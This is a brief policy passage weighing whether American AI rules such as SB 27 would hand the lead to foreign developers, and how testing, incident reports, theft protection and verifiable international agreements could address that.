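If American rules slow American companies, a less careful foreign developer could take the lead. This worry is strongest for long limits on research, such as those in SB 27. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, see the bill as a way to gain time for a more durable slowdown, which would have to include other countries.

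The concern that rules help foreign rivals is a much weaker objection to requiring testing, incident reports and protection against theft. These measures take little time, and a foreign rival that can't steal an American model has to build its own. A government can also apply its rules to every company that sells in its market, as the EU does, although those rules wouldn't cover models that a foreign army or laboratory keeps for itself.

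For those, governments would need an agreement and a way to verify compliance. Training frontier models currently takes very large data centres with specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, so inspectors would at least know where to look. Finding the sites will become harder if developers learn to train dangerous models with far less computing power.
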